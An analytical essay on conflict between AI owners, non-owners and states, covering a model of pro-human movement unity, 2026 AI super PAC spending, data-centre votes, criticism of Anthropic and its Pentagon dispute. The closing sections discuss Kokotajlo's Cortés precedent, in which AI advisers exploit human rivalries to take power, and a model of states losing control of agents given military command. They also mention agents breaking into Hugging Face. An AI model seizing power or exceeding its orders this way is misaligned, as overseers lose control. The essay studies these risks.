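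The pro-human movement consists of m groups and its opponent of n groups. They fight one battle at a time, with one group from each side. The pro-human movement loses the conflict when it has lost m more battles than it has won, and wins when it has won n more than it has lost. In total the replacement movement is s times as strong, and each side divides its strength equally among its groups. A group's chance of winning a battle is proportional to its strength, so the pro-human movement wins the whole conflict with probability

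q = (1 − x^m) / (1 − x^(m+n)), where x = sm / n.

(If x is exactly 1, q is m / (m + n).)

If the replacement movement is united and twice as strong as the pro-human movement, a united pro-human movement wins the single decisive battle a third of the time. If the pro-human movement splits into two groups, it can survive one more defeat, but each group is so weak that the movement wins the conflict only 24% of the time.

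A movement doesn't always gain by uniting. Against an opponent that is twice as strong but split into ten groups, a movement split into two groups wins 84% of the time and a united one wins 80%. If that opponent is four times as strong, the split movement wins 39% of the time and the united one wins 60%. Park and Tegmark prove that full unity is best against a strong enough opponent, and then assume that the AI industry is that strong.

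Even when unity is best for the movement, it may not be best for each member. Uniting costs a member c now. Victory brings the member a benefit in every later period, and B is what all those benefits are worth today. A member wants to unite only if

B × (q if united − q if divided) > c.

In the first example, unity raises the chance of winning by 9.5 percentage points, so someone who values victory at 100 would pay up to 9.5 for unity. Any single member can veto the merger.

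Members are less willing to pay if they care little about the future or underestimate what AI will do to them, because B is then smaller. They may also misjudge the industry's strength. A member who thinks the industry is ten times as strong as it is expects unity to raise the chance of winning from 5% to only 9%, and would pay about 4. A member who thinks it is a tenth as strong as it is sees no reason to unite, since two groups would win 97% of the time anyway. Members who expect to gain from AI replacement will veto unity even if it is free. Park and Tegmark call these members "collaborationist".

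Park and Tegmark conclude that people whose jobs AI is already taking have to convince others that their own jobs are next. In 2022 some digital artists believed the threat from image generators was overhyped and decided to wait. A year later the generators were much better, and many artists had lost income. Hollywood's writers went on strike early, in 2023, and won contractual protection against AI. Park and Tegmark also cite older campaigns, such as the packaging industry's advertisements against litter, which directed attention away from the firms that made the packaging. They call this evidence preliminary. They picked cases that fit their model and did not look for divided movements that won.

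In 2023 they criticised Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, for stressing present misuse of AI over future dangers, which could isolate the people already suffering harm. By September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were doing the opposite, warning loudly about future dangers. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained that this pushed aside present harms such as the military use of AI, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). Either emphasis can divide current victims from future ones.

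### Harmed and invested

The common threat in this model is AI companies and their supporters, who are human. If everyone in the pro-human movement united, non-owners would be bargaining against owners. The model does not cover a coalition of owners and non-owners against AI agents.

The model also gives each member a single benefit from victory, either positive or negative. Park and Tegmark discuss specialists who earn large salaries by automating other people's work, but not workers whose pensions hold shares in AI companies. These workers have reasons both to oppose AI replacement and to welcome it.

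Owning shares can weaken a person's opposition to a company even when the stake is too small to make them a supporter. In the earlier example, a harmful release costs everyone $1,000, and people with $15,000 of shares break even. A person without shares gains $1,000 if the movement stops the release, and would pay up to $95 to unite the movement. A person with $10,000 of shares would lose $667 of profit if the movement won, so they would gain only $333 and would pay only up to $32 for unity. If joining costs $50, the non-owner joins and the small shareholder stays out, although the release leaves both of them poorer.

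Park and Tegmark's veto rule is also unrealistic in two ways that partly offset each other. A real movement can go ahead without people who object, but people can also leave the contributing to others and still benefit if it wins. The veto rule prevents this free riding by making everyone's consent necessary. Elections make it harder for objectors to block action and reduce free riding, because a majority is enough and voting takes little effort.

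### AI money on both sides

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the US elections of 3 November 2026. Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The table combines figures on the two main networks from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* and Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

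| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| AI money behind it | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic and Dario Amodei |
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

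These totals are much higher than the $79 million that the writer Molly White's tracker recorded across 68 House and Senate seats. Her figure is lower partly because it leaves out state races, such as the Florida governor's race, where Leading the Future spent over $2 million. Most of the $79 million was spent before November, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

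The largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of advanced AI models. Leading the Future spent about $8 million to oppose him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the money helped to defeat Bores but did not elect an opponent of the law. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, thinks Leading the Future wanted to intimidate other lawmakers, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

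Leading the Future also lost support over its campaign against Bores. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman backed out of giving a second $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, said in October that he would not donate again. Some employees who hold OpenAI shares objected to their president funding the push for light regulation, though they stood to gain from it.

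Leading the Future then spent cautiously, putting about $10 million into the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finishing with just over $20 million in the bank. By late October, only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept cited in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The 41 victories are therefore weak evidence of what the money achieved. Money may matter more in primaries, where voters know less about the candidates. On election night, White, in *Election results*, counted 88 seats where AI or cryptocurrency money had entered the primaries, and in 80 of them it had achieved its goal. But donors who choose likely winners would also have a good record.

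When the network did take a risk, it lost. Two committees linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, which President Trump won by 18 points in 2024. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, spent more than $445 million on the elections, nearly four times as much as the two AI networks together. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and the Brockmans gave $50 million, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler. These donors care about many issues besides AI, so we cannot treat all of this money as spending by owners to protect their agents.

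Owners' money went to opposite sides in the Bores race, which we would not expect if owners formed a single faction. Whatever Anthropic's motives, non-owners who want regulation have found an ally with more money than they could easily have raised themselves. Guardrails Alliance, a newer committee that wants strict rules and opposes the industry's candidates, spent a little over $2 million on the races described in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

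The two networks fought mainly over how strict safety rules should be and whether federal law should override state law. Neither issue determines who receives the agents' profits, so the owners could disagree about control without arguing about money.

### Data centres on the ballot

Voters could express their opinion of AI more directly in local ballot measures on data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Stan reports that voters rejected the facilities in 40 of 41 such measures that day. NDTV Profit counts 43 cities that voted to restrict them.

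Opponents of data centres mention electricity prices, water shortages and pollution. According to *AI Zillionaires Are Starting to Get Scared* (Wilkins, 2026), the investor Mark Cuban thinks the real cause is anger at AI and at the wealth it concentrates, for which data centres "have become a proxy". The votes don't show which explanation is right, because people worried about power bills and people worried about human extinction can both vote no.

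Data centres nearly meet Park and Tegmark's conditions for unity. The harm is local and visible, voting takes little effort, and a small town can plausibly win. The votes also affect bargaining power. A company that one town refuses can usually try the next, but that is harder if 40 towns out of 41 refuse. Still, somebody in these towns had already cared enough to force a vote. Most towns in the country have not voted, and some of them will want the tax revenue.

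Polls suggest that the unease is widespread. Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. A YouGov poll that Wilkins cites found that three-quarters of Americans favour heavier regulation. In another exit poll result, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial" or "major" factor in their decision. This last figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it does not show which way the issue moved voters, and people often call an issue important when a pollster names it.

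The races for Congress are harder to interpret. Democrats won across the country, including in Texas, and several of their candidates campaigned against data centres. Miller and colleagues present the results as a warning to politicians who side with the AI industry, but party seems to explain more of the result than AI does. Most of the Republicans in close races whom either network supported lost, including those with money from the pro-regulation side. If voters had mainly been punishing politicians for siding with the industry, Public First's Republicans should have done better. The ballot measures are better evidence because they concerned only data centres.

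A majority that agrees about AI may still not get a law. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election, so industry donors need only 41 senators to block one. But the candidates they funded may not stay loyal. Byron Donalds, the Republican whom the network helped elect governor of Florida, supported state AI rules that its donors oppose.

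### One statement, opposite aims

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* fifteen days after the election and one day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation".

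At least 80 people had signed by the time The National reported on it. Some, such as Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, want AI development to stop. Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos, founded a movement to make it go as fast as possible. Max Tegmark also signed. In Tegmark's own model, Verdon would probably count as a collaborationist and so be expected to veto any joint effort against AI companies.

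The signatories could sign together because the Statement attacks one company and proposes no policy. Verdon fears that Anthropic will use safety rules to shut out competitors, according to Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*. Elmore's side wants much stricter rules for everybody. If Anthropic stopped lobbying for regulation, Verdon would get what he wants, but Elmore would have a new reason to object. The signatories are a coalition only in a weak sense, since they would have nothing to share if they succeeded. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything" but all see the danger of a company that thinks its own dominance is good for everyone, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*.

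The signatories also include owners. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which hosts open models that compete with Anthropic's. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, another competitor, though he left in 2025. George Hotz and Verdon run technology companies. Other signatories, such as the novelist Joanne Harris and the head of the Authors Guild, represent people whose work AI may replace. Competing with Anthropic gives a company a reason to oppose Anthropic, but not AI agents in general. Dellinger thinks many of the signatories are sincere but adds that the reasons for wanting Anthropic slowed are usually self-serving.

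The signatories had little effect on investors. Tegmark urged people to think twice before buying Anthropic's shares, which opened the next day about a third above the offer price.

### The cost of signing

Hendrycks also said that many AI safety groups had privately agreed with the Statement but felt unable to sign "without risking relationships or future funding". He concluded that Anthropic had almost captured the groups that are supposed to hold it accountable.

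If he is right, an owner's money can divide its critics even when they agree with each other. In Park and Tegmark's terms, the lost funding would be part of c, the cost of joining. The company would not have to threaten anyone. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of their shares, and the company has its own Public Benefit Fund. A small AI safety nonprofit could reasonably hope for some of that money and worry about offending the people who will distribute it.

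However, the evidence is thin. In the remarks that Dellinger quotes, Hendrycks names no group and reports no threat or withdrawn grant. He organised the Statement, so he has an interest in saying that its support is wider than the list shows. Groups may also have stayed away for other reasons. Nathan Lambert, who advocates open AI models, agreed that Anthropic seeks power but found the wording too strong. The leaders of several safety groups did sign, including Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Andrea Miotti of ControlAI. A fair test would be to compare who funds the safety groups that signed with who funds those that didn't. Hendrycks's claim would be far more convincing if this showed that groups expecting money from Anthropic's founders or staff signed much less often than others with similar views.

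Anthropic did not immediately answer The National's request for comment, and news reports from the days after the Statement contain no direct reply. It had already answered similar criticism. In September a spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal lobbying, defended the draft bill that critics considered self-serving. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes him as writing that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted, and that federal law should override state safety laws only if it set a stronger standard. Mowshowitz replied that the draft did not meet that condition.

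Amodei gave the fullest answer in October, replying to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. He listed decisions that had lost Anthropic money or goodwill, including a delayed model, its support for a California safety law, its refusal to sell to Chinese companies and a dispute with the US military. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these decisions hurt the company, though he thinks circumstances forced some of them. The list is good evidence that Anthropic does not simply maximise profit, but it doesn't bear on the signatories' main charge, that the company is racing to build something it calls dangerous. Anthropic has long replied to that charge that others would build it first.

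The Center for AI Safety also alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*. Yet the network that Anthropic helps to fund spent $15 million on the co-author of New York's law, and gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote California's and won a seat in Congress. Both can be true, because a company may want a milder version of a bill and still prefer its author to a politician who wants no bill. Supporters of strict rules have to decide whether to accept Anthropic's help on those terms, given that the other large source of AI money in the elections spent against them.

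## States as owners and commanders of AI agents

Governments write the rules that voters ask for, but they also tax AI companies, sometimes own shares in them, and buy their agents. A state therefore has its own reasons to want agents to succeed, and these can lead it to side with owners, non-owners or neither.

### What a state earns

Most states gain from AI companies mainly through tax. The United States takes 21% of a company's taxable profit, which works much like a 21% stake without votes. This tax has raised little from AI developers so far, because OpenAI loses money and Anthropic can deduct past losses from its first profits. Founders and employees pay tax sooner. Each Anthropic founder sold about $280 million of shares at the listing, and the tax on that sale is about $67 million at the top federal rate of 23.8%.

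Agents could also shrink revenue from taxes on personal income and payrolls, which supply more than four-fifths of US federal revenue. An unmarried worker earning $100,000 generates about $28,500 a year in federal tax, including the employer's payroll tax. Suppose an agent replaces this worker at no cost. The employer's profit rises by about $107,700 and its tax by about $22,600. If the worker finds a similar job, the government collects both amounts. If not, it loses about $6,000 a year and may also have to pay benefits, although it recovers some money through tax on any dividends the company pays.

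Governments have mostly counted on the better outcome. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

Some states also hold shares in AI companies or their suppliers.

| State | Holding | Say in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About 10% of the chipmaker Intel, received in 2025 for $8.9 billion in subsidies | No board seat; normally votes with Intel's board |
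| United Arab Emirates | Stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI through MGX | Small minority holdings |
| Singapore | A stake in Anthropic through its fund GIC | Founders can outvote it |
| China | 1% of a main subsidiary of ByteDance, which makes the chatbot Doubao | One of three board seats |

China's 1% stake brings in almost no profit but puts a government appointee on the board, while the US government's 10% stake in Intel does not come with a board seat. Abu Dhabi has invested in three rival developers, so it gains when the whole industry grows and has little reason to care which of them wins.

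Defence is the one gain that a state cannot collect through a tax or a fund. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Claude reportedly helped in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Al Jazeera. In the chain of ownership, a military customer is an operator working within the developer's limits, but in 2026 the American government refused to accept them.

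### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States. In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production. Dario Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential.

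Anthropic did not give way. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. He signed the formal finding four days later, on 3 March, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The label, which the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries, let the Pentagon stop its contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work.

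Without the label, refusing would have cost Anthropic a contract worth at most $200 million, which the company now earns in little more than a day. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars of business, though no court has assessed the figure. The Pentagon worsened the company's disagreement point by interfering in its dealings with other customers.

OpenAI also weakened Anthropic's position when it said, hours after Hegseth's announcement, that it would supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said its contract still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. By then, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees had warned in an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, that the Pentagon was trying to play the companies off against each other.

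The Pentagon has a serious argument that it is odd for Anthropic, an unelected company, to decide what an elected government's armed forces may lawfully do. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, made a more practical point on CNBC on 20 November, saying that Anthropic's terms rule out weapons development and asking "who's in the supply chain for the Department of War besides weapons developers?" Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reposts the remarks. The department also feared that people could die if a model refused an order during an operation.

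These are good reasons to buy from another supplier, but weaker reasons to stop a contractor from using Claude. The Pentagon also used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, which fits poorly with the idea that Claude is dangerous. The government had allowed six months to phase Claude out, which partly explains this use. But officials were also keen on Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding security flaws, which Michael described in May as "a separate national security moment".

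### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to bring challenges in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation he had made under a defence procurement statute. She found that it punished Anthropic for speaking in public, and that the government wanted to make an example of the company.

The other designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld it two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The court asked only whether Hegseth's finding was reasonable, and resolved doubts in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The government had shown that Claude once refused to answer researchers at one agency,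 and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation. The majority did not claim that Anthropic meant any harm, and held that the 2018 law, unlike the procurement statute, does not require a bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the law as requiring one.

The government gave up its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery, but the judges still found a risk because Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). By that standard almost any developer controls the agents it sells, since every developer trains its models. The ruling would then let the government exclude any developer whose terms it dislikes.

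Anthropic made roughly this complaint when it asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. Its petition said the ruling "confers virtually unchecked power on the Secretary" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A week later 17 former national security officials, among them Avril Haines and Susan Rice, supported the request. They argued that developers will stop building in safeguards if the Pentagon can designate a company over any safeguard it dislikes. On 18 November the government asked the court to refuse, saying the case raised no broad legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects a rehearing, because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels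 Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). News reports up to the end of November showed no decision, so the designation still stood.

The government has not gained command of Claude, since the limits remain and Michael says the Pentagon no longer uses it for war. But the government has left Claude's developer worse off for refusing, and the next developer will know that.

Non-owners inside the United States are the people mass surveillance would watch, and in this dispute an owner protected them more than their own government did. That protection is fragile because a company can change its terms whenever it likes. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unsafe development in the same month that it refused the Pentagon. Foreigners had less protection, since Anthropic's exception covered only domestic surveillance and its objections did not keep Claude out of the Iran war.

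### Washington and Beijing

Both governments say that stopping AI development would do their countries too much harm. Trump calls AI "almost completely good" and opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for superintelligence, is his administration's preferred name for AI.) His officials argue that a pause would give China the lead. Chinese officials talk less about a race and more about development. They present AI as a source of growth that China is entitled to, and American limits on selling advanced chips as an attempt to hold China back.

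Export controls on chips are Washington's strongest hold over AI agents it does not own, since no developer can train a frontier model without the hardware. The government has loosened these controls and now licenses some sales of Nvidia's H200 processors to China. In December 2025, Trump said the United States would take 25% of the proceeds. If the sales go through, the US government will earn money from the growth of Chinese agents.

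US and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade negotiations in September (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). At a summit later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a direct channel for reporting AI incidents and on what the White House calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China called the talks an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026), and neither side described them as a way to slow its development.

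In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China would exchange methods for testing models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command" (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the meeting included this agreement. In November 2024, by contrast, Xi and President Biden had published a narrower commitment that humans would keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

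If Bessent described the Shenzhen agreement accurately, it covers much of what Anthropic had asked for on autonomous weapons. An American official announced the principle in the same month that government lawyers were defending a penalty against Anthropic, which had tried to write it into a contract. The government might answer that it objects to a company setting the rule, and that a promise between presidents is easier to adjust in a war, though this also makes the promise weaker.

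The incident channel could matter sooner. When agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company did not know for days whose they were. A military that found unknown agents in its own network might well blame a rival state for a company's test that had gone wrong. The channel would help only if the company had told its government, and OpenAI's delay over Australia's Medicare portal makes that doubtful.

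A state should care about accidents more than a firm does, because its own citizens are among the victims. With the same payoffs as in the race between two firms, a state would be willing to slow down alongside its rival if more than two-thirds of the damage fell on its own people. Agents on the internet can cause damage across borders, so the domestic share may be much lower. Each state also suffers from the other's accidents whatever it does itself, which makes a joint agreement worth more but gives neither state a reason to slow down alone.

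### Cortés and his allies

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) that rivalry between humans might help AI agents take power, using three conquests of the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, against an Aztec empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory with 168 soldiers, seized the emperor and ruled for years through puppets. Afonso de Albuquerque took strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal with about a thousand men, against enemies who sometimes had more cannon.

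In each case the invaders had some advantage in technology, but Kokotajlo thinks it was too small to explain the result. He thinks they were also better at strategy and diplomacy. They found local rivalries and took sides in them. In the final assault on Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and, on Kokotajlo's figures, between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. The Spaniards were also divided, and Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that came to arrest him.

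Kokotajlo concludes that AI would not need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take power. He imagines a conflict between humans with AI advisers and humans without them, rather than between humans and robots. The side with advisers wins, and by the end the advisers are the real rulers, using the humans who obey them to put down those who don't.

The obvious objection is that smallpox killed enormous numbers of people in the Americas. Kokotajlo replies that the disease arrived after Cortés had entered the capital, that it struck his allies too, and that it played no part in Afonso's victories. His claim that the conquistadors had few failures is weaker. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force sent to arrest Cortés, took about 300 men inland in Florida in 1528, and four survived. Narváez had won no lasting allies, so his failure supports Kokotajlo's point about diplomacy, but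 it also suggests that conquest by a small force was less reliable than the three famous cases imply.

### What Tlaxcala kept

Cortés's most important ally was Tlaxcala, an independent state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. Its warriors fought the Spaniards in September 1519 and joined them only after losing, as the historian Charles Gibson stresses in *Significación de la historia tlaxcalteca en el siglo XVI* (1954). In Briefly's *Indigenous allies saved the Spanish on the Night of Sorrows*, the historian Andrea Martínez Baracs is asked whether this was an alliance or a subordination and answers, "We can say both". The Tlaxcalans were careful not to look defeated or let anyone sack their city, and the Spaniards offered them help against an old enemy.

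Spain's allies also misjudged what they were joining. In central Mexico, a victorious city-state usually took tribute and left local politics, religion and trade alone. Spain was building an empire that governed its subjects directly. The archaeologist David Carballo thinks this is why the allies expected a different outcome (*Native conquistadors*, Oxford University Press, 2021).

Kokotajlo writes that the Spaniards later betrayed their allies and broke their treaties, but the historians describe a slower and more mixed process. Tlaxcala governed itself for decades as a recognised "Indian Republic" and repeatedly petitioned the Spanish king, who granted many of its requests. The table, mostly from Gibson's account, compares the grants with what happened.

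| Matter | On paper | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Tribute | Exemption | Tlaxcalans paid every year from 1521 |
| Forced labour elsewhere | Exemption | They worked on Puebla's cathedral and other projects |
| Land | Royal orders against intrusion | Grants to outsiders multiplied by the end of the century |
| Government | A native council | Strong around 1550; by about 1600 officials had gone to prison over unpaid tribute |
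| Honours | A city title and a coat of arms | Kept |

Some Tlaxcalans did well. Gibson has the impression that the nobles, but not the commoners, at times almost exploited the Spaniards. *Indian Lords, Hispanic Gentlemen* shows that one noble family still held its rank and local offices late in the colonial period. Tlaxcala's leaders chose the alliance, while its commoners paid most of the tribute. Treating Tlaxcala as one party hides this division, much as treating humanity as one party hides the division between owners and non-owners.

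The council's power lasted about as long as Spain needed it. In 1550 there were few Spaniards in the province and many Tlaxcalans. Epidemics and immigration then reversed the balance, and the royal orders did not prevent this. The council's decline resembles the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear from AI more than a sudden betrayal.

### If Tlaxcala had owned the Spaniards

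Tlaxcala allied with Cortés against the Aztecs but did not own him or his men. It could not send them home after Tenochtitlan fell, and it had no claim on their profits beyond what they chose to give. A state that owns its AI agents has a claim on their profits and can in principle switch them off when the war is over. The agents also cannot defect to a rival that makes a better offer.

Two rival states could replace the company and the non-owners in the three-player example, where a joint front was worthwhile only while the agent was free to work with either side. Ownership stops the agent from exploiting their rivalry as Cortés did, but it also removes the owner's financial reason to join forces with its rival.

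But ownership is useful only to the extent that the owner has control. Cortés had superiors, yet he sailed against the orders of the governor of Cuba, who had organised the expedition. The Spanish crown was entitled to a fifth of the treasure, close to today's American corporation tax rate. In 1522 the king made Cortés governor of the conquered land. A state that profits when its agents exceed their orders may forgive them, especially if the victims are foreigners.

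Rivalry can also lead a state to give its agents more power than it would like. Suppose putting agents in command of its forces gives a state an advantage worth 4 units, at the expense of a rival that keeps humans in command. Each state that does this runs a 10% risk of losing control of its agents, which would leave both states 20 units worse off.

If the rival holds back, going ahead is worth 2, an advantage of 4 minus an expected loss of 2 from the risk of losing control, and holding back is worth 0. If the rival goes ahead, holding back is worth −4 − 2 = −6. Going ahead too cancels the rival's advantage and leaves a 19% chance that at least one state loses control, which is worth −3.8. Both states therefore go ahead, and each is 3.8 units worse off than if neither had. If each state's risk of losing control were above 20%, each would hold back as long as the other did, so the outcome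 depends heavily on whether governments know the real risk. The numbers are invented, but both states in the example own their agents outright, and this does not prevent the loss.

Cortés had to fight his way to an alliance, whereas AI agents in military command would already be inside the state's defences, with their owner's permission. It is harder for a state to put agents in command when a separate developer can refuse, as the Pentagon found. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, lists possible nationalisation among the political risks of investing in Anthropic. A government that took over a developer would own the agents, command them and write their rules, with no separate company able to refuse.
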